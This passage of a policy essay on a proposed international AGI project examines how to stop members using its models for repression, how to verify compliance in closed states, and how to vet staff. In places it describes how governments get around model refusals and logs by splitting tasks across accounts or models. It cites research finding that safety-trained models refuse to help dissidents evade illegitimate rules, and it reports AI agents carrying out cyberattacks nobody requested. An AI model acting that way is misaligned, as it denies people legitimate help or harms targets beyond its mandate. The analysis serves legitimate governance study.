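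Better technology may not remove every obstacle to repression. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article in the Journal of Democracy, describes local officials who manipulate the figures their superiors use to judge them, and citizens who wear masks, use coded language or move to private chats. A regime must also choose between punishing too many innocent people and missing too many opponents. A more capable model would make fewer of these errors, so AGI could weaken this restraint.

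### Seven barriers and the ways round them

The simplest barrier is a treaty clause that bans members from using the project's models for repression. Forethought's draft treaty has one line on this, a commitment not to use AI "to persecute people on its own soil". The line appears among the benefits for countries in good standing, beside the promise to respect their sovereignty. The draft does not define persecution or make clear whose soil it means, and persecution is not a reason to lose good standing. A clearer ban would give other members grounds for complaint and make it risky for officials to ask openly for help against critics.

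A government could get round the ban by calling repression policing, counter-terrorism or city management. The same system often does all of these. Ryan and colleagues describe the "City Brain" of Pudong, a district of Shanghai. The specification for one part of it called for software that would spot illegally parked cars and also raise an alarm when crowds gathered. If the project approved such a system for parking enforcement, it could also help the government prevent demonstrations.

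Developers can also train a model to refuse to help with repression. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) to shape the values of its models. A passage quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* says that, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic gives the order. If such training were reliable, it would restore some of the resistance that a ruler avoids by replacing soldiers and officials with machines.

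AI models do not yet reliably refuse requests that could aid domestic repression. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, put 55 plainly worded surveillance requests to ChatGPT, which gave substantive guidance on 33 of them. Hussain chose the requests to explore a range of possible outputs, and some could have been ordinary technical tasks, so the figure does not show how often ChatGPT would help a secret police force. The result does point to a lasting difficulty, because software that recognises faces across several cameras is much the same whether the customer is an airport or a government tracking its opponents, and the model may have no way to distinguish the two.

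Rules trained into a model can also serve the government. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, gave ten models political requests that were identical except for the country involved. Chinese-developed models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China. They were also more likely to refuse to help organise people than to help express an opinion, even when the gathering would be peaceful and support the government. The experiments cannot show whether Chinese regulation caused this.

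Safety training may also unintentionally lead models to withhold help from dissidents. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) report in *Blind Refusal* that safety-trained models routinely refuse to help people evade rules, including rules imposed by an illegitimate authority. A model could therefore refuse to tell a journalist how to get past a censor, but help the censor write a harmless-looking program for sorting text. The project would need to write rules that distinguish between these requests, and its members might not agree on which authorities are illegitimate. If each country could tune its own version, as Goldstein and Salib propose, a repressive government could write the rules for the version it uses.

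Hosted access through an API would keep a ministry from training away the model's refusals or running unlimited copies in secret. But the ministry could use the hosted model to write software or label examples, then build its own system from the results. It could also reasonably argue for getting the weights, because police files contain private information that few governments would want to send abroad.

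Customer checks would let the project refuse prison operators and the political police, or limit them to certain functions. But a government could apply through a different ministry, a research institute or a private contractor. Excluding contractors that do business with the police would also be hard. According to Ryan and colleagues, iFlyTek began as a voice recognition developer, and its technology is used in surveillance, policing, prosecution, courts and prisons. A rule broad enough to exclude every such supplier might deny the country much ordinary software.

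Usage logs, which record what customers ask and what the model answers, can expose a pattern that no single request reveals. On successive days, a customer might ask for a program to collect public posts, a way to group accounts by opinion and a tool to match accounts with home addresses. Each request might pass by itself, but the project could use the logs to connect them, unless the customer spread the work over several accounts or did the most revealing part on another model. The logs would also contain the messages that the ministry had intercepted, so the project would have to protect the logs from its own members.

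An outside auditor could check that the project enforced its rules even against a large investor by inspecting samples of the logs and sending the model test requests. *The Dictatorship Eval* could serve as a model for these tests. Its scenarios include building a mass surveillance system and searching user data for a company's critics. But such tests cannot show what a government does with the answers. In Shanghai, according to research that Ryan and colleagues cite, prosecutors gave defendants an AI system's final recommendations without full information about its data, algorithms or accuracy. If the government kept an auditor out of police stations and courts, the auditor would know little more than those defendants did.

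The last barrier is withdrawing access, which stops further use and gives other customers a reason to obey the rules. Withdrawal can be partial. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Interpol stopped Russia from sending wanted-person alerts directly to other members and required its headquarters to review them first. An AGI project could similarly block a country's police uses but allow medical ones. But the government would keep the lists and software the model had already produced. Forethought's draft also counts enforcement as a major decision, so the United States could veto it to protect an ally.

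### What a ban would add

A government that cannot use the project's models will use other tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. The user also described operations that ran Chinese models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on local machines.

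OpenAI could connect the plan with the report because it could see both conversations, so the case is evidence that usage logs are useful and that refusal has limits. OpenAI banned the account, but bans have not ended such requests. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (2026) describes another group of accounts, probably based in China, that sought help designing systems to monitor social media.

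A ban on the project's models limits only what those models add to the tools a government already has. They might add very little to matching faces or deleting posts that contain a forbidden phrase, but they could add much more in languages that existing models handle badly. Ryan and colleagues report that DeepSeek and most other commercial models are not good enough at languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan to monitor them effectively. The Chinese government is paying for special models because the market for them is too small. An AGI that could do nearly all human work would presumably understand these languages, so withholding it could protect some of the people the state most wants to watch.

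The value of a ban also depends on how quickly AI improves. If progress is gradual, a free model six months behind the project's might be a reasonable substitute, but in Forethought's fast case it would be a very poor one. So a ban that seems nearly useless today could withhold a huge advantage during an intelligence explosion. If the project's members also stopped training frontier models elsewhere, as Forethought proposes, models outside the project would improve more slowly.

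But a ministry that could not get the project's AI might spend its money on local companies, which would then build better substitutes. Beraja and colleagues found that two years after a company's first police contract in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, including some for commercial customers.

### A ministry looks for extremists

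The interior ministry of an authoritarian member might upload two million private messages and ask the project's model to find the "extremist" ones. OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a similar request from a user who wanted help with plans and promotional material for a tool that would scan social media for supposed extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said the customer was a government. A second user wanted a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. OpenAI banned both users but could not confirm that any Chinese agency had used either tool.

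The project can infer very little from the ministry's choice of word. Russian courts have declared Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation and the "international LGBT movement" extremist. A 2017 regulation in Xinjiang treats certain beards and face coverings as signs of extremism. But the ministry might be looking for people planning a bombing, and refusing all help would leave the country's citizens less safe.

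Accuracy matters because real plots are rare. Suppose 200 of the two million messages contain plans for violence. A model that finds 99% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would produce 198 correct alarms and nearly 20,000 false ones. If it wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 of the rest, there would be about 200 false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms would be correct. This is a strong argument for letting police use a better model. But if the ministry could use its own definition of extremism, the same improvement would help it find peaceful critics with few mistakes.

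The project could treat the parts of the request differently:

| What the ministry asks for | Legitimate purpose | Danger | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translate the messages | Read evidence about a suspect | Reading a minority's messages in bulk | Allow for named suspects in a specific investigation |
| Find plans for violence | Prevent an attack | A definition that grows to include protest | Allow with the project's own definition and checks on samples |
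| Find extremist opinions | Little that the search for violence would not serve | A list of critics | Refuse |
| Match anonymous accounts with names | Trace a threat | Exposing dissidents | Allow only after independent review of the threat |
| Rank people by future risk | Direct police attention | Punishing people who have done nothing | Refuse |

These limits would prevent the model from doing the whole job, but the ministry could use it for the permitted parts and finish the work elsewhere. Translation looks like the most harmless part but could help the ministry most, because an ordinary model could search the messages for critics once they were in Chinese. The table therefore limits translation to named suspects, though the ministry could still invent a criminal investigation of anyone whose messages it wanted to read.

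Interpol has had the same problem with invented or political charges. Its constitution forbids it to take part in political, military, religious or racial matters. A member can ask Interpol to issue a red notice, a request for police around the world to find a person and hold them pending extradition. Some governments have obtained red notices against exiles by accusing them of terrorism or ordinary crimes. China kept one against Dolkun Isa, a Uyghur activist living in Germany, for about two decades, until Interpol deleted it in 2018.

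Later that year Thailand detained Hakeem al-Araibi, a footballer who had fled Bahrain, on a red notice that Bahrain had requested. Australia had already recognised him as a refugee, so Interpol's policy should have prevented the notice. Interpol cancelled it within days, but Thailand held him for more than two months. Interpol now reviews notices before it publishes them and has a commission that hears complaints. An AGI project would need both, but complaints would be less useful to it. The target of a red notice usually finds out about it, if only on arrest, whereas someone whose messages a model had flagged might never learn that the project was involved.

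A 2021 European Union regulation requires companies to get a licence to export cyber-surveillance products, even those not on the EU's control list, if the authorities tell them that the customer may use the products for internal repression or serious human rights violations. If a company's own checks reveal such a use, it must report it. The rule is a useful model for customer checks because it makes the supplier do some of the investigating, and the supplier often knows more about the customer than a licensing office does.

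But it would fit AGI badly. The regulation covers products specially designed for covert surveillance, so it would not cover a general-purpose model, even if a ministry used it only for that. Export rules also apply to foreign customers, whereas an authoritarian member would be a part-owner using its own project's product. And enforcement can be slow. In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the spyware company FinFisher over an unlicensed sale to Turkey from 2015. A project would do better to control particular uses of its models than to classify the models as dangerous or harmless.

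### The Pentagon's objection to limits

Democratic governments also resist suppliers' limits on how they use AI. Anthropic asked for assurances that the US Department of Defense would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. As Metz reported in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the government rejected any restrictions, citing national security. According to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for those purposes, so by its own account it was defending its freedom to choose.

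On 27 February 2026 Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told the Pentagon to label the company a supply chain risk (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026, *Anthropic Designated a “Supply Chain Risk”*). Anthropic challenged the label in two courts. In August a federal court in California found that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel version under a different law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the label and that one judge dissented.

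The D.C. Circuit majority held that the Pentagon had enough support to conclude that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), reports that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In a petition for rehearing by the full court, quoted by Bot Mutiny, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The ruling still stood as of mid-November.

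Anthropic was able to sue the government and win one of its cases, whereas a Chinese company that refused to help the police would have no comparable protection. The dispute is still a bad sign for a joint project, because trained rules, hosted access and withdrawal all require someone outside a government to keep some control over the model that government uses. The United States might accept such control more readily under a treaty it had helped to write than from a private contractor. But it might also demand a national security exemption, and China could then claim the same exemption for Xinjiang, where it describes its policies as counter-terrorism.

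## Checking compliance in closed societies

A member of any joint project, such as either partner in the proposed US-China laboratory, could vote for caution on the board while secretly building its own AGI. The other members would then be holding back for nothing, so verification should mainly establish that no member is running a separate AGI project. This kind of assurance is also a key aim of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

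The assurance has to come quickly. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for reliable warning before a cheater gains a meaningful advantage in advanced AI. During an intelligence explosion, that warning might have to come within weeks.

### What an open society reveals

A treaty can give every member the same inspection rights without giving them the same information, because governments learn a lot about each other from people who are not inspectors. In the United States, a reporter could find a data centre's building permit, a senator could question an unusual budget item, and an engineer could go to the press. American insiders already speak out about AI. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called on the government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute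 for Progress, an American think tank. In a closed society, where the press, courts and private citizens can reveal little that the government hides, inspectors would have to find nearly everything themselves.

Fear could greatly reduce the chance that insiders expose a secret project. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project has 500 insiders, each with a 0.5% chance of exposing it in a given year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody talks is 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 8%, so the chance of exposure is about 92%. If fear cuts each person's chance to 0.05%, the chance of exposure falls to about 22%. Over six months, the two figures are about 71% and 12%.

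Insiders do not act independently, because they have the same bosses and security rules, and they all hear what happened to the last person who talked. Suppose that in half of all years each insider has a 1% chance of talking, and in the other half nobody dares to talk. Each insider's average chance of talking is still 0.5% a year, but the chance of exposure in a given year falls from 92% to about 50%.

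The number of people who understand the project matters as much as how willing each one is to talk. If only 50 of the 500 know what they are building, and each has a 0.5% chance of talking, the chance of exposure is again about 22%. A democracy that hid a project's purpose from most of its staff could therefore be as hard to monitor as a dictatorship that told everyone on the project. AI will probably make this worse. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that once AI can do most AI research, a covert project will need computing power but few human experts. If 50 people know about the project and each has a 0.05% chance of talking in a given year, the chance of exposure that year is about 2.5%.

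It is not known how often insiders report wrongdoing. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) randomly sampled 30 cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. Over 90% were insiders, at least 87% reported wrongdoing for apparently moral reasons, and four received death threats. But all of them spoke up, so the sample cannot show how many others stayed silent. Scher suggests cash rewards, like those the US financial regulator pays to people who report fraud, and asylum that extends to a whistleblower's family. Asylum would be of little use to a Chinese engineer whose family could not leave China.

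### Why a closed state resists inspection

Members could try to make up for the lack of leaks with more inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that a state with nothing banned to hide might still refuse inspections, because an inspection that shows whether a military base holds prohibited weapons may also show how to attack the base.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that monitors it. If we leave out the discounting of future payoffs, the first state keeps the agreement when

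[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Suppose, with invented values, that a member state would lose a benefit worth 10 if the agreement collapsed. A period of secret work would cost it 1 and have a 10% chance of success, and success would bring a gain of 60. The state would then comply if the monitor had at least a 44% chance of detecting work that had not yet succeeded. If the gain rose to 80, the monitor would need a 67% chance. The gain from AGI could be enormous, so the members would want a very high chance of detection.

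Security concerns limit the chance of catching a cheat. Suppose inspections that caught more than 60% of cheating would reveal so much that the monitor would be tempted to attack. The two states could then reach a deal when the gain from cheating was 60 but not when it was 80. Coe and Vaynman show that without this limit a deal is always possible, because perfect monitoring would leave the monitor no worse off than having no deal. A joint project is riskier for the monitor, because a cheat could leave with knowledge it would never have had without the project.

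Without inspections, outsiders learn less about a closed state than about an open one, so it has to accept more inspection before they believe it is complying. It also loses more from each visit, because inspectors may notice things that the government hides from its own people, such as corruption or dissent in the army.

Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and inspectors wanted to search palaces where he lived. He had reason to fear inspections, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence that he still had weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman argue that if inspections had not endangered his regime, Iraq could have accepted them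 in full and avoided the war.

### What the Soviet Union hid and what it showed

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, which the government presented as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, which officials blamed on contaminated meat. Western governments suspected the truth but knew few details until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

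Tens of thousands of people worked on the program. If 30,000 people had each had even a 0.05% chance per year of exposing it, an invented figure for a closed society, we would expect about 15 exposures a year. Either very few of them understood what they were part of, or those who did were far less likely to talk than that.

The convention had no inspectors, so the case shows what a closed society can hide when nobody is allowed to look. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) notes that the convention still has no standing verification system, partly because the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Data centres pose a similar problem, because the chips that train a banned model can also run a hospital's software.

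The same Soviet government accepted close inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. In the early 1980s the United States had asked to inspect almost any missile site at any time. The Soviets refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept such inspections of their own factories either. The later American proposal limited access to one production plant, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles made there.

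According to Coe and Vaynman, Soviet politicians had also come to believe that the military opposed inspection largely to hide its own waste and incompetence. This happened under Mikhail Gorbachev, when the country was becoming more open, so the treaty is weaker evidence about what a state becoming more closed would accept.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) found no known major failures in the verification systems of the INF Treaty or of START and New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons. The systems detected the few known serious violations, though any that went undetected would not be in the record. The older system of nuclear inspections, which concentrated on sites that governments had declared, missed major violations. A secret AGI laboratory would be undeclared, so it is the kind of site that such inspections miss.

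Even good inspections last only as long as the host country allows them. Russia suspended its participation in New START's transparency process in early 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*.

### Finding chips and data centres from outside

A government can silence an engineer more easily than it can hide a large data centre. Checks on chips, buildings and electricity use therefore depend less on openness than checks that rely on people speaking up.

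Chip tracking follows each new AI chip from the factory to a known data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think this is feasible because chip production depends on so few companies. Nearly every state relies on the same Taiwanese foundry, there are only three major makers of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds ways to check on chips after delivery, including video inspections and short-notice requests to send back a chip, which would expose an owner who had passed it on.

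Members could track chips made in Taiwan without China's help, but tracking chips made in China would require access to Chinese factories. Tracking new chips would also miss existing ones, including those already smuggled into China. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owned them. They expect investigators could trace many of the others, leaving around a million unaccounted for.

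Satellites can search for buildings that might hold such chips. A site with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. One automated classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten base their threshold on this single analysis and note that intelligence agencies may do better. They also warn that a government might manage to hide even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

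The table compares what satellites can detect with what a hidden site could do. It uses Forethought's training threshold of 10^27 operations and assumes that each chip runs at 40% of its peak speed. The last column applies MIRI's figure for past progress, which is that the computing needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year.

| Hidden site | What gives it away | Time to reach 10^27 operations | Time to train an equally capable model three years later |
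|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100s | A huge power supply and cooling plant | 10 months | 11 days |
| 10,000 H100s | Large cooling equipment on a small building | 8 years | 3.5 months |
| 1,000 H100s | Little, since hospitals and hotels have similar cooling units | 80 years | 3 years |
| 100 H100s | Almost nothing, since it fits in a 12-metre container | 800 years | 30 years |

Today, a site small enough to escape satellites would be far too slow for a training run of this size. After three years of ordinary progress, a site near the limit of what satellites can detect would be fast enough. After a year of the 100,000-fold growth in Forethought's fast case, a container-sized site could in principle complete the run in three days. The secret project would need the improved methods, but a member of the joint project might already have them. It could also skip most of the training by starting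 from a copy of the joint project's weights.

Records of electricity use would help find smaller sites, but only if the local power company handed over accurate data. Aircraft could photograph buildings more closely, but the host government would have to allow the flights. Both tools are therefore much weaker in a closed society that does not want to cooperate.

Intelligence agencies can monitor a state without its permission by intercepting messages, tracing payments for chips and recruiting spies. Arms treaties from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreement to New START accepted some monitoring of this kind, such as satellite surveillance, and barred states from interfering with it. But spying on people is harder in a closed society. The West learned about much of Iraq's hidden weapons work only because Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. A government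 that detects a breach may also be unable to show the board its evidence without exposing its source, so the other members would have to take its word.

### Tools that need the host's help

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), data-centre inspection is ready to use, but it takes a lot of labour and does not provide continuous monitoring. MIRI's draft agreement would also require each country to declare every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be present and approve in writing before anyone started a training run above 10^22 operations. The draft also asks governments to avoid keeping AI chips alongside computers used for other purposes. This should ease Coe and Vaynman's trade-off, because inspectors would see fewer secrets unrelated to AI.

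Inspectors need access to undeclared sites as well as declared ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice challenge inspections of any site in a member state, with no right of refusal, but no state has ever asked for one. In MIRI's draft, the US-Chinese executive council would have to approve a challenge inspection by consensus, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. The Convention's default is better because an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its executive council vote to stop it.

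Once inspectors know where the chips are, they can check what the chips are doing. They could measure power use and network traffic, put monitoring devices on the chips, or rerun part of a declared job to see whether the results match. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 study from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, finds that countries could probably verify compliance with rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need purpose-built hardware and a data centre that all sides had checked, where they could analyse sensitive records without revealing them.

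This would resemble the INF sensor, which checked one thing about a missile and revealed little else. Daley doubts that anyone can separate the necessary information from the rest so cleanly for AI. Even brief reports on chip use could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and a rival could store the reports and analyse them later with better AI. Daley therefore wants the inspected state to be able to check what the monitors collected, kept and passed on, but says that whether this would work against another government is still conjecture.

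Checks on chip use depend more on access than on a free press, so they could work in China if its government agreed to them. They cannot cover chips that inspectors have not found. As a partial remedy, Scher suggests examining the code of training runs on known clusters for unfamiliar methods. A secret laboratory that developed a better method on a few hidden chips would then risk exposure when it tried to use that method on a larger, monitored cluster.

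Embedded evaluators would watch a laboratory from inside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) commits Anthropic, the company he runs, to giving outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. They would examine the company's finished models and how it trains them, report incidents, and check whether it keeps its safety promises. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. Scher cites the inspectors the US nuclear regulator has stationed full-time at every American nuclear power plant since 1978.

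An evaluator who attends meetings and reads code every day is much harder to fool than a visitor. But evaluators in a Chinese laboratory would need the government's permission to be there, and their colleagues might be afraid to tell them anything. The evaluators would also see only their own laboratory, so they could miss a secret project in another city. The United States might be just as reluctant to admit Chinese evaluators to Anthropic. Both sides would more easily accept evaluators from countries they trusted, though the members would have to screen these evaluators as they would the project's own staff. Amodei proposes coordinating with authoritarian governments only "to the extent this is possible".

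Interviews depend most on openness. Scher estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough for inspectors to question many of them. To guard against misconduct, he suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee the interview. In an autocracy, this could put an official in the room with someone who might want to accuse the government. Interviewing a large random sample in private would be safer, because the government could not tell who had talked. Inspectors could also ask employers where their best researchers had gone. If several dozen leading scientists had stopped publishing and nobody could say where they worked, the members would have grounds for a challenge inspection.

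### Secret programmes in democracies

China would also have reasons to doubt American compliance. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, yet Harry Truman learned the details only after he became president. The press did not expose the project, but Soviet spies infiltrated it, and the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that Western scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and guessed that such a project existed. The National Security Agency collected Americans' phone records in bulk for over a decade before Edward Snowden's leak in 2013 forced the government to admit it.

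An American AGI project might be well hidden too. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) finds it unclear how far existing law would protect whistleblowers in a project led by the US government. Congress has also weakened the rule against refusing chemical weapons inspections, through a 1998 law that lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. A secret project is harder to hide in an open society, but China could not rely on that openness instead of inspections.

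Private companies complicate American compliance. Daley points out that governments would sign the agreement, but laboratories, cloud providers and chipmakers would do much of the work of complying with it. Each has its own secrets and reasons to resist. A company could split a banned training run among several cloud providers without the US government noticing, and China might assume that the government had ordered it. Companies may not know what their own systems are doing. Amodei describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's AI agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack.

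Private ownership also helps with verification. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less dangerous at civilian companies than at military sites, because companies hold fewer state secrets. That advantage shrinks as AI companies do more work for the armed forces.

Since no combination of tools would catch every breach, the members would have to decide how much uncertainty to accept. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on this in early 1963, when the United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three. Daley notes that neither number was based on seismology, which could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The treaty the two countries signed that year did not ban underground tests.

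Testing verification tools together before negotiations begin would give both sides a shared idea of what the tools can detect. The Institute for Progress recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Scientists set a precedent by spending two decades testing ways to monitor a complete ban on nuclear tests, but Daley thinks joint work on AI would have to move much faster.

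## Vetting staff from rival states

A joint AGI project would recruit researchers from every member state, and some of them might secretly work for their own governments. Others might join in good faith and start doing so years later, after officials at home threatened a relative or offered a career. Inspecting a member's territory would not catch either group, because they work in the project's laboratory.

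How much damage a spy could do depends on what the members have agreed to share. In the laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, both governments would have the finished model anyway, so the main danger would be a scientist who took unfinished methods to a secret laboratory at home. In Forethought's plan, China could buy votes but would hold no part of the model's weights. A spy who copied the weights would give China the most valuable thing excluded from its membership.

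### What China can demand of its citizens

American politicians who want to keep Chinese researchers out often cite China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires all organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Article 14 allows intelligence agencies to ask citizens for the help they need, according to the Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions*.

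Murray Scot Tanner argued on Lawfare in 2017 that China's National Intelligence Law shifted citizens' duties from defence to offence. The law defines national security so broadly that almost any subject could count as intelligence work, at home or abroad. At a U.S. Senate hearing on the national laboratories, one speaker went further and said that Chinese law compels citizens to disclose information that could serve the country's strategic goals.

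The text partly supports a narrower reading. Article 8 requires intelligence work to respect human rights and people's lawful interests, and Article 14 lets agencies request help but does not require citizens to volunteer what they know. The law allows up to 15 days' detention for obstructing intelligence work, but does not make clear whether a scientist in California who ignored a request would be obstructing it. In 2019 Li Keqiang, then China's premier, denied that the government asks Chinese companies to spy on other countries.

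On either reading, an agency can ask a citizen for help, and the citizen is legally expected to give it. The dispute matters less than it seems, because few Chinese citizens could rely on a court to protect them from the security services, and the government can pressure people by jailing their relatives without using Article 7. In 2018 Chinese authorities detained relatives of Uyghur journalists who worked for Radio Free Asia in Washington. Some of the journalists were American citizens, so checking passports would not have identified everyone China could pressure. Iran has put similar pressure on the families of journalists at the BBC's Persian service.

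### From hiring to dismissal

A theft from Google shows what different checks can and cannot catch. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer, joined the company in May 2019 and began stealing files three years later, when a Chinese start-up was trying to recruit him. By April 2023 he had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of AI secrets to a personal cloud account, according to VOA Chinese's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

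Vetting usually starts with identity and career. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order governing foreigners' access to American government laboratories, requires most foreign researchers to list every job since they were 18, with no gaps in the past ten years. Those from the countries the department considers riskiest fill in a longer questionnaire, and counterintelligence staff check their names against government records. Such checks can expose a false degree or a hidden military post, but they would probably not have stopped Ding, since prosecutors dated his first theft to his fourth year in the job.

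Checks for conflicts of interest have to continue after hiring. While working as an engineer at Google, Linwei Ding negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese company, founded another and applied to a talent programme run by the Shanghai government. An AGI project could require all staff to declare outside jobs, investments and government funding each year, and compare their answers with company registers. The US Energy Department requires foreign researchers to report a change of employment within 30 days.

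Limiting access by role reduces what a dishonest employee can reach. The Energy Department approves a person for a particular subject, place and period, and the period cannot exceed two years if the subject or the person's country is sensitive. In an AGI project, a safety tester could send the model questions without being able to download it, and cooling-system technicians would need no access to the model.

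The project could also separate sensitive work, so that the team improving the training method never saw the tests of military skills. Separation can make problems harder to solve, which is why Robert Oppenheimer let scientists at Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs, discuss their work across groups. In an AGI project, an engineer who saw only a small part of a training run might not realise that the model was becoming dangerous. Separation also protects weights better than ideas, since a good scientist can remember how to train a model but can't memorise its weights.

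The next safeguard is monitoring, which Google applied late. In December 2023, Ding told company investigators that he had kept no confidential material, and he signed a statement about deleting files. Days later, Google reviewed its security logs and camera footage after learning that he had presented himself in Beijing as the head of his own company, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*. An automatic alarm for bulk copying might have caught him more than a year earlier. It would also have applied to every employee, so nobody would have had to decide who looked suspicious.

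Staff under pressure need a reason to report it. If an engineer who reports a threat to her parents loses her job, the next one who is threatened will keep quiet. The project could promise a move to less sensitive work at the same pay, along with the family asylum that Scher suggests for whistleblowers.

The United Nations failed to give such protection to Vladimir Yakimetz, a Soviet translator on loan from his government. He applied for asylum in the United States in 1983. The UN barred him from its building and let his contract expire, although his superiors thought well of his work. A UN tribunal rejected his complaint, and in 1987 the International Court of Justice found no error that justified overturning the decision. An AGI project would give its staff more freedom to refuse orders from home if it employed them directly, on contracts that did not depend on a government's approval.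 China's arrest of Interpol's president showed that senior officials face the same pressure.

People who lose their access also need a way to appeal, because it is easy to suspect someone of espionage and hard to prove it. In January 2026 a jury convicted former Google engineer Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts in August because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that he would benefit the Chinese government. He called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). Ding received a prison sentence of one day short of a year and must pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer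 Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

A vetting office would usually have much weaker evidence than that jury had. It could reasonably suspend an employee's access on suspicion alone, as long as it kept paying them and decided the case quickly. The Energy Department allows 30 days to respond to new information about a researcher and another 45 to make a final decision after a suspension. Dismissal should require more proof and a hearing before people who took no part in the investigation. If some of the evidence was secret, an advocate with a security clearance could challenge it on the employee's behalf, as British immigration tribunals allow.

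### Whose clearance counts

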